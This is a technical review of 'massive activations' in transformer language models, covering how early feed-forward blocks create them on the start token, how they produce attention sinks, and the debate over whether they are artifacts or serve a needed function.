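# Massive activations in transformer residual streams: removable artifact or functional necessity?

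## Massive activations and the dispute over them

Massive activations are a few extremely large numbers inside trained transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, most of them small. A few entries grow to thousands of times the typical size, whatever the text is about. They appear at one or two fixed positions in the list, mostly for the first token of the sequence. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and measured it across many models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found it again in 12 public models of up to 397 billion parameters, including members of the Qwen3.5 family, which use standard attention in only some of their layers.

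Researchers agree that massive activations exist but disagree about whether they are a side effect of how transformers are built or serve a function the model depends on.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. The model first looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. The length d stays the same throughout the model. It is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model that is a standard test case in this research. Each slot in the list is called a dimension (some papers write "channel" or "feature"), and the number in it is called an activation.

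The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original lookup plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, is the source of the usual picture of it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

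A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block makes its own addition. Write $h_i$ for the vector that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ for the block's computation. Then

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)).$$

In the pre-norm layout, each block normalizes its input but not its output. Most major models use this layout, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Nothing in the formula limits the size of $h$, so a block can add a very large number to the stream, and the number stays there until a later block subtracts it.

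Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a cheaper substitute for an older kind of normalization. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

(The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Doubling every entry of $x$ leaves the output unchanged, so a block responds to the direction of its input vector and hardly at all to its length. The dimensions also share one denominator, so a huge entry in one of them shrinks all the rest. For example, a vector of 4,096 entries in which one entry is 2,622, one is 1,547 and every other is 0.2 has a root-mean-square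 size of about 47.6. With the gains set to 1, the two large entries become about 55 and 33 after normalization, and the others become about 0.004. If the two large entries were also 0.2, every entry would become 1.

Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens. From each normalized token vector, learned matrices produce a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The token at position $t$ then gives the token at position $j$ the weight

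$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the queries and keys, and it collects the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$. The function that turns raw scores into weights in this way is the softmax. Many such units, called heads, work side by side in each attention block. Softmax weights are always positive and always sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still spend its whole weight somewhere. And because a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, the token at the first position (the start token, whatever word it happens to be) sees nothing but itself, while every later token can see it.

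The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In models of the Llama type it computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where the $W$s are learned matrices and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. After the last block the model applies RMSNorm once more, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for each possible next token. Training then works backwards from the prediction error. It computes how the error would change with each number along the way, a quantity called the gradient, and adjusts the matrices accordingly.

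### How large they are and where they sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive when its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude at that layer. This definition is loose, as they acknowledge. The fifth-largest value they found in LLaMA2-7B, 156.9, exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median, but they count only four massive activations in that model. Massive activations are so much larger than the rest that the exact threshold hardly matters in models of this size.

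| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | start token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | start token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | start token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, hold almost steady until layer 30 and fade in the last layers. A text with a period or newline produces four of them, two on the start token and two on the first such mark, while a text with neither produces two. Their values barely vary with the input. Over 100 long sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas the standard deviation of an ordinary activation is often larger than its mean. Explaining how the start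 token gets these values requires looking at particular early feed-forward blocks. The values then plateau because the residual stream carries them along. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests this in small networks by removing the residual connections, and finds that massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely fail to spread to later ones.

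The dimensions are fixed for a given model, but they have no special meaning in the architecture. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their random training seed. The three leading dimensions were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no overlap. Within a training run, the leading dimensions are established early and then stay the same.

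McClendon and colleagues also point out that the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 do not carry over to small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. They instead use whichever dimension has the largest activation on the token that attracts the attention. Much of the experimental evidence on massive activations comes from small models, because testing a change to the architecture requires training a new model from scratch. In such work, "massive" often describes a pattern (the same dimension is far larger than the rest on the same few tokens) rather than a size.

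### Outlier features, residual sinks and attention sinks

Large activations were known before 2024. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) defined outlier features as dimensions whose magnitude reaches at least 6.0 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6 percent of the tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 such large values per sequence, all in six dimensions. A massive activation is a single, far larger value on one token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole dimension with moderately high values on many tokens. When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 definition to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none in a dimension that carries massive activations.

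In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "residual sink" for the kind of outlier that Dettmers and colleagues had described, a fixed dimension that stays large on most tokens. The separation between these outliers and massive activations in the LLaMA2 models does not hold everywhere. In Qwen3-235B, dimensions 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 on the start token, and dimension 1423 is also high on most other tokens, so it is both a residual sink and the site of a massive activation. Other models, including Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, have residual sinks alone. The largest value that Qiu and colleagues measured in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was only 38.5, but its dimension 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens. Evidence about residual sinks therefore does not necessarily apply to massive activations, even when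 a single theory is meant to explain both.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Sinks are defined by attention weights, whereas massive activations are values in the residual stream. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found them while trying to make models read very long texts with limited memory. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens of the text along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered, not their content. The researchers attribute sinks to softmax, which requires each head's attention weights to sum to one. The weight has to go somewhere,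 and the start token is the only one that every later token can attend to.

Attention sinks are common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the start token often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the start token and the first period from layer 3 onward, immediately after massive activations appear on those tokens. The two are still distinct phenomena, because some changes to the architecture remove the massive activations but leave the sinks.

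### What "necessary" could mean

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, sorts the literature into two camps. One considers massive activations an artifact, citing several modifications that shrink them with little or no harm to the model's predictions. The other considers them, or the attention sinks that accompany them, functional, arguing for example that they keep token vectors from blending together over many layers or stabilize gradients during training.

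Much of this evidence is compatible, because "necessary" can mean at least three things.

- Dependence: a given trained model fails when someone takes its massive activations away.
- Irreplaceability: nobody can train an equally good model that has no massive activations.
- Needed function: massive activations do a job that something in the model has to do, though perhaps not they themselves.

If removing massive activations breaks a trained transformer, that model depends on them. Other transformers may not need them, because a different mechanism could serve the same function, but every transformer would still need some way to serve it.

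The three claims call for different experiments. Researchers test dependence by editing a trained model, and the models tested so far clearly do depend on their massive activations. Setting just four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B wrecks its predictions. Irreplaceability is a claim about every possible trained model, so one equally good model without massive activations refutes it, at least at that model's scale and by the measure of "equally good" used. A small model that matches on prediction error might still do worse on long documents, or its training recipe might become unstable at a hundred times the size. The claim that massive activations serve a needed function is the hardest to settle. If a model does well without them, either the function was never needed or another component now performs it, and telling which requires knowing what the function is.

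Several statements about massive activations sound contradictory but make different claims. Sun, Chen and colleagues call them "indispensable bias terms", meaning that models that have them depend on them. In the same paper, they train a small model that has none and performs just as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue against irreplaceability. They deny that the overlap of massive activations and attention sinks is a "functional necessity", because either can be absent from a model that predicts equally well. Qiu and colleagues use "essential" in their title to describe an effect that outliers produce, and they also produce that effect by other means.

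Five views of what massive activations are have shaped the debate.

- On the view that one stream is doing two jobs, the residual stream has to serve both as a scratchpad and as the source of the final prediction, and massive activations are an improvised fix for the conflict; Vemula tested this by splitting the stream in two.
- On the view that they are a by-product of normalization, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues defend, pre-norm lets extreme values pile up in the residual stream and RMSNorm converts them into a nearly constant vector that attention sinks can exploit but do not require.
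- On the attention-bias view of Sun, Chen and colleagues, they draw attention to tokens whose contribution is always about the same, and so supply a constant term that standard attention has no parameter for.
- On the rescaling view of Qiu and colleagues, large values matter for what they do to the denominator of a normalization, through which they adjust the size of all the other components.
- On the gradient-regulation view, which Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) put forward in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, the gradients of many later tokens converge on the start token during training, and a large vector there damps them on their way back through RMSNorm.

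None of the five views depends on massive activations being irreplaceable. The attention-bias, rescaling and gradient-regulation views each propose a function for them and another way to perform it. According to the other two, a different architecture would have no use for them. The dispute is over whether massive activations serve a necessary function and, if so, which one.

### Why the answer matters

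Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal values, and attention weights are among the first they examine. A large weight on a token suggests that the model is retrieving information from it, but that reading is wrong if most of the weight in most heads goes to the start token for reasons unrelated to its content. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models trained without massive activations might have attention maps that are easier to interpret. They also cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a few dimensions of GPT-2, with values up to 3,000, dominated several standard measures of similarity between token vectors. A researcher who considers these values an artifact can reasonably filter them out before any other analysis, but if they serve a function, filtering removes part of the mechanism under study.

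The other practical concern is low-precision inference, which saves memory and time by storing numbers in 8 bits or fewer. A common method, absmax quantization, divides every number in a block by the largest magnitude in it, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. If the largest value is 2,622, the steps are about 20.6 apart, and any value with a magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero. In the crudest case, where the whole layer shares one scale, only about a hundred of the some 40,000 activations in the LLaMA2-7B example would stay nonzero. Giving each token its own scale limits the loss of precision to tokens with massive activations, but it does little for outlier features, which are large on nearly every token. Dettmers and colleagues handled those by keeping the affected dimensions, about 0.1 percent of the total, in 16 bits and the rest in 8.

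Workarounds of this kind assume that the large values will be present. If massive activations are irreplaceable, number formats and chips will have to accommodate them for as long as people use transformers. If another component can serve the same function, or if they have no function, developers can train models that never form them and don't need the workarounds.

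## How the start token acquires them

Massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B. Researchers have traced them to a few rows of weights in a single feed-forward block.

### One block writes them and another cancels them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the largest values through the network. They number attention and feed-forward blocks in one sequence, so the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B make 64 blocks, with feed-forward blocks at the even numbers. Block 4, in layer 2, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Block 62, in layer 31, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, so the sum returns to normal. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

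The blocks in between barely change the values, typically adding amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Without the cancellation, the large values would cause the final RMSNorm to shrink everything else in the start token's vector, and the model would predict nearly the same second token whatever the first one was.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the layer where the values first appear the massive emergence layer. It places this layer at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, which contains block 14, and at layer 2 in Mistral-7B. It reports layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) finds the values in layer 2 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two writing blocks, 8 and 10, in neighbouring layers. When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block from the emergence layer, massive activations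 still appeared in the middle of the network, though they faded in deeper layers. One layer is mainly responsible for the massive activations, but other parts of the network can evidently produce large values too.

The plateau can also break up into separate spikes. Su, Sun and colleagues compared models that mix standard attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant, using between 3 and 24 linear layers per standard layer. When standard layers are rare, massive activations spike in the layer just before each one. As standard layers become more frequent, the spikes join into a plateau. The residual stream carries a value forward unless a later layer changes it, so the models with separate spikes must be cancelling them and writing them again. This suggests that the massive activations are related to standard attention.

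### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

Let $x$ be the normalized vector that enters the feed-forward block, with the gains folded into the weight matrices so that $x$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. For each $i$, the block computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, which we can think of as the output of a hidden unit. Dimension $k$ of the block's output is the sum of these hidden-unit outputs, weighted by the entries $w_{ki}$ of $W_{\text{down}}$.

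For tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that SiLU, the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, changes the numbers so little that one can leave it out. The output is then

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top).$$

Each term multiplies two projections of the same vector, so the output is quadratic in $x$. Because the matrix $S_k$ is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular directions $s_j$ (its eigenvectors), each with a strength $\lambda_j$ (its eigenvalue), and

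$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot x)^2 \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and the direction $s_\star$. The second approximation holds only for the dimensions that carry massive activations. There, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than all the others, while ordinary dimensions have no such outlier.

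RMSNorm has fixed the length of $x$, so the output depends only on its direction. With $d = 4{,}096$, a vector that points exactly along $s_\star$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda_\star$. For a vector in a random direction, the squared cosine of its angle to $s_\star$ is about $1/4{,}096$ on average, so it produces about $\lambda_\star$. The same weights can therefore write a very large value for one token and barely change its neighbours.

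The massive dimensions of LLaMA2-7B share nearly the same $s_\star$, so a token that triggers one triggers all of them. The ratio between their values stays almost fixed because it depends only on the eigenvalues. Matrices $S_k$ of this unusual size occur only in the blocks that write the values and those that cancel them.

The quadratic form makes the jump abrupt, but massive activations can arise without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with other designs. The largest value was 3,818 in the standard design, 688 when a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block, and 637 with attention blocks only. In the two alternative designs, the values grew over several layers.

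### The weights responsible

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies unit 7890 in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B as a "super neuron". Its gate and up vectors are exceptionally long, and its output weights are close to zero except in a few dimensions. These include 2533, one of the two dimensions that carry massive activations in this model. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives the same pair of numbers, locating the model's "super weight" at row 2533 and column 7890 of an early down-projection matrix. A super weight is a single parameter whose removal can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that such a unit is so effective because its gate and up vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, are nearly parallel. The product $(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$ is therefore close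 to a square, and large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$ then magnify it.

Oh and colleagues had already traced massive activations to the hidden units of an early feed-forward block, where they appear one step before reaching the residual stream. They define the top-$k$ massive weights as the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce the $k$ largest hidden values when the first token is a beginning-of-text marker. For $k = 5$ in Llama-3-8B, these rows contain 40,960 parameters, about 0.0005 percent of the model. The block is in layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.

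Oh and colleagues then ran two opposite tests on Llama-3-8B. Setting the five pairs of rows to zero raised average perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7 and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.0 to 39.4 percent. Keeping those rows and zeroing all the others in the same two matrices, which removed several thousand times as many weights, raised perplexity only to 21.0 and left accuracy at 71.0 percent. They conclude that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the second test left the feed-forward blocks of the other 31 layers intact. It shows that, of what this one block contributes and the rest of the model cannot replace, most is the massive activation.

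### Models in which the approximation fails

The derivation above assumes that SiLU barely changes the gate values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models by comparing the gate values before and after SiLU. In LLaMA2-7B the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.97. It was only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, so SiLU changes the vector drastically in those models. They judged that only LLaMA2-7B met the assumption even approximately.

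They propose a different trigger, a single dimension of the block's normalized input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is dimension 894. In one sequence of random tokens, its value was 8.8 on the start token, where every other dimension was below 2 in size, and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the remaining tokens. Suppose the entry $z$ in such a dimension $i$ is very large. Hidden units with a positive gate weight on $i$ then open in proportion to $z$, and SiLU shuts those with a negative one. What remains is

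$$y \approx z^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,w_j,$$

where $G$ and $U$ are the gate and up matrices and $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The output is still quadratic, though SiLU now acts as a switch that selects which columns take part. In LLaMA-3.2-1B a single column, number 1417, dominates the sum almost completely, and that column has the shape of a massive activation: a few large entries and thousands of small ones.

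The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite $z$, and 8.8 is far from that limit. Mao and colleagues ran two experiments that help to judge it. They fed the block random vectors and found that massive activations appeared when the largest entry was moved into dimension 894, but not when it was moved into dimension 0 or 1742. A large value in dimension 894 is therefore enough, but whether it is needed is less clear. They also overwrote dimension 894 on the start token and measured the average attention the token received in the next layer. This stayed near 0.89 for values down to −2.5 and dropped to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. The start token was thus still a strong sink when its value in dimension 894 was zero, which is close to that of an ordinary token. Either the token's other dimensions can also trigger the amplifier, or a much smaller spike is enough to produce the sink.

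### Why the start token triggers it

For most tokens, the output of an attention block depends on the text, because it mixes values from many earlier tokens. The start token has only itself to attend to. A softmax over one score gives a weight of exactly 1, whatever the score is, so the attention block reduces to

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1) = \Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\,x_1 = M x_1,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the values and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps them back to the width of the stream. The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that it consistently steers the first vector towards $s_\star$.

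When placed at the first position, 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items developed massive activations. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share was at least 98 percent. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values. At later positions, vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations.

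A fixed map does not by itself explain this result, since it still sends 32,000 different vectors to 32,000 different places. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of what distinguishes the start token. Each value vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all tokens share, of length $\alpha$, and a part of its own in a random direction. If a token mixes values with attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the result is

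$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Averaging preserves the shared part and partly cancels the individual parts. For the start token $\sum_i p_i^2$ equals 1, while for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten others it is 0.1. First-layer measurements fit this trend. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. But it is 0.82 at the second, and in Llama-3.2-1B the first two positions average 1.04 and 1.03. Such small differences can hardly explain why the effect is nearly universal at the first position and rare at the second, so the feed-forward blocks probably respond to direction as well as length. Peng and colleagues do find that start-token vectors from different texts share a fairly stable direction after one layer and point almost the same way after two. Training presumably shaped $M$ to make this happen,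 but how is an open question.

Direct interventions support the importance of self-attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 in LLaMA2-7B from attending to anything before it, and it became an attention sink. Llama-3-8B gave the same result. Part of this result follows from the architecture, which encodes position only in queries and keys. These make no difference to a token that can attend only to itself, because its single attention weight is always 1. If the block applies in every layer, token 10 therefore undergoes the same computation as it would at the start of a text and must acquire the same massive activations. The new finding is that later tokens then attend to it even though it is not first. In another test, the researchers left the attention pattern alone and stretched the token's attention output away from the average value vector. Enough stretching also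 produced a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. This fits the model above, in which averaging normally removes the individual part.

A run of repeated first tokens is a natural version of the same experiment. Averaging identical values returns the same value, so every copy in the run looks like a start token. Li, Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated tokens develop massive activations through the same kind of super neuron.

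Periods and newlines acquire massive activations differently. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the learned gains of the early RMSNorms, which makes them unusually large after normalization. In several heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, which puts it in roughly the same situation as a start token, which can attend only to itself.

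Being first is not always enough for a token to acquire massive activations. In Mistral-7B, Oh and colleagues found them on the first period rather than the start token, unless the text opened with the beginning-of-text marker. Peng and colleagues measured how often a head's average attention to the first position exceeds 0.3. Removing the marker cut that rate from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B, but only from 94 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which prevents distant tokens from attending to the first one. Training is therefore less likely to produce a mechanism that depends on the first token's position.

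### From massive activation to attention sink

Every attention block applies RMSNorm before computing keys. In the earlier example of a vector with 4,096 entries, this turned the two massive activations into about 55 and 33 and shrank the rest to about 0.004. When the gains are 1, no output can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so attention never receives values in the thousands.

That vector is nearly the same for every start token. The 4,094 small entries contain whatever distinguishes one word from another, but they make up less than 0.002 percent of the vector's squared length. Even if two start tokens had opposite signs in all of these entries, the cosine similarity between their vectors would be above 0.9999. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before block 4 and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

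A key is a linear function of the normalized vector. If $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the columns of the key matrix for the two massive dimensions, then

$$k_1 \approx 55\,c_a + 33\,c_b.$$

If the columns have similar lengths and unrelated directions, all the other dimensions together contribute about 0.4 percent of the key's length. The start token's key is therefore practically a constant of the model, and a head can learn queries that match it. If the start token's score is 9 points above every other token's, it receives 89 percent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that in sink heads the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the start token's key than to other keys, while in a typical non-sink head they are about equally far from both.

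Learned gains make the real vector less extreme than the example. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the vector after normalization in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, the first layer to receive massive activations as input. Dimension 2533 had a value of 1.26, while the other dimensions had an average size of 0.0048. The large entry is about 260 times that average, but the small entries are not quite negligible because their combined length is at least 0.3.

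Massive activations are only one way to build a constant key, since models trained with other kinds of normalization develop sinks with much smaller activations.

### Which comes first

If massive activations cause attention sinks, the activations should not appear after the sinks. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared the layer where the largest value on the first token jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The activation jumped two layers before attention did in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

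When both jumps occur at the same layer, the result is hard to interpret because attention runs before the feed-forward block within each layer. Li, Jiang and colleagues also see this in LLaMA2-7B, but they measure the vector as it enters the layer, so the previous layer had already written the large values. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues find the sink mainly in layer 8, right after the emergence layer, but they also see some of it in layer 7's attention, before that layer's feed-forward block has run. They suggest that the start token's direction has already become rigid by then, and that the feed-forward block amplifies it.

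A massive activation can also appear before the sink without causing it. When Li clamped the massive dimensions, the sink collapsed in Llama-3-8B but survived in GPT-2 and Pythia, the two models in which the activation clearly appeared first. GPT-2 can also mark the first position through the learned position vector it adds to each token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these components weakened, removed or moved the sink. There is thus good evidence that massive activations cause sinks in Llama models by producing a constant key, but in GPT-2 the two occur on the same token without the activation causing the sink.

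## The view that one stream is doing two jobs, and its test

In LLaMA2-7B, one block writes the massive activations, 28 layers carry them, and another block cancels them just before the model makes its prediction. This looks like a workaround, and in June 2026 Vemula tested the hypothesis that the underlying problem is interference between the residual stream's two jobs. Layers use the stream as a scratchpad, writing intermediate results to it and later clearing them. The model also decodes its prediction from the stream's final contents. If massive activations exist only because of this double role, a model that keeps its prediction separate from its intermediate results should not need them.

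### Why two jobs in one vector might conflict

Space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers that read from it. Clearing out old content would therefore be useful, because layers could reuse the space.

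Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear information from the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such erasure in a four-layer model, where later heads remove what earlier heads wrote. Direct logit attribution is a common method that estimates a component's effect on the prediction by decoding its output directly. Erasure misleads this method because it counts information that is removed before the model makes its prediction.

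Clearing is awkward in a standard transformer because addition "can only accumulate" (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Delta Learning*). Suppose an earlier layer has set a component of the vector to 5 and a later layer has to change it to 2. The later layer must infer the current value and output −3. If the value was actually 6, the same output leaves 3, because the update doesn't compare the result with the target. If the layer clears too little, scratch work remains in the vector from which the model decodes its answer. Clearing too much may damage the part of the answer already there.

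Monea and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, describe a related conflict. The vector for the token at position $i$ has to produce a prediction of the next token, and it also has to supply the keys and values that every later token reads. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, the gradient that reaches this vector is

$$\nabla \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla \ell_j.$$

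The first term improves the token's own prediction, and the sum makes the token more useful to later tokens. For the start token of a 1,000-token text, the first term comes from a single prediction and the sum from nearly a thousand. If the two jobs conflict anywhere, they probably do so at the start token, which is also where massive activations appear.

Monea and colleagues separate the jobs by inserting an extra learned token after every input token and making all predictions at the extra tokens. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) notes that this design predicts better than a standard transformer but needs 1.6 to 1.95 times as much computation per token. The same paper gives the two streams separate weights and finds that prediction works best when it starts from a fresh vector. Continuing the stream that stores the context raises the loss by 0.025 nats per token, or about 2.5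 percent in perplexity. Sharing a vector therefore seems to make prediction slightly worse. These designs separate a token's prediction from what later tokens read, whereas the hypothesis Vemula tested concerns all scratch work.

### A constant that the readout barely sees

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from LLaMA2-13B. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) applies a singular value decomposition to the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each vocabulary item. The decomposition yields 5,120 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies each. Cancedda calls the weakest 5 percent (256 directions) "dark". The model can write to them with little direct effect on its prediction.

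In the fourth layer, the feed-forward block adds a very large vector to the start token, almost all of it in the dark directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers, which erase it and then replace it with one that encodes the prediction for the second token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues independently locate the same events. In their numbering, block 8 of this model's 80 blocks writes the massive activations, and blocks 78 and 79 cancel them.

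Cancedda also tested what the dark directions do by running the model on 405 English prompts and deleting parts of the vectors. After the fourth layer, prediction error stayed high until Cancedda restored the dark directions. Cancedda then swapped these parts between texts. Because every text began with the same marker, the swap changed every token except the start token. This time, the dark directions had no special effect. They mattered again when Cancedda deleted them from the start token alone. Their main job is therefore to hold a signal on the start token that is the same for every text, which Cancedda identifies as the signal behind the attention sink.

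We would expect all of this if the start token's residual stream has to both supply a constant that later tokens need and predict the next token. The model stores the constant where it hardly affects the readout, then replaces it with the prediction just before the final RMSNorm. Otherwise, the constant would cause the RMSNorm to shrink everything else, including the prediction.

The hypothesis can also explain why the values are so large. A very large value stays relatively stable even when many layers write to the same dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, 57 blocks lie between the one that writes the massive activations and the one that cancels them, and each can add something to those dimensions. If each added 10 with a random sign, the total would typically drift by about 75, which is much larger than an ordinary entry but only 3 percent of a massive activation of 2,622.

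Cancedda's findings fit any account in which the start token's vector mainly serves other tokens, so they do not show that the constant exists because of the double role. Testing that would require training a model without the double role.

### What a separate readout should change

Suppose a model keeps its answer in a separate channel that no layer can erase. Layers can then use the other stream freely, because the model no longer decodes its prediction from it. Constants in that stream can't interfere with the readout, and the last layers don't have to remove anything before decoding. If massive activations are an improvised fix for the conflict between the stream's two jobs, training should no longer produce them. In particular, the readout channel should not contain a fixed dimension that is far larger than the others on the start token.

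A finding from image models makes this prediction plausible. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied transformers that divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2, one such model, about 2 percent of the patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch contains little information that its neighbours lack.

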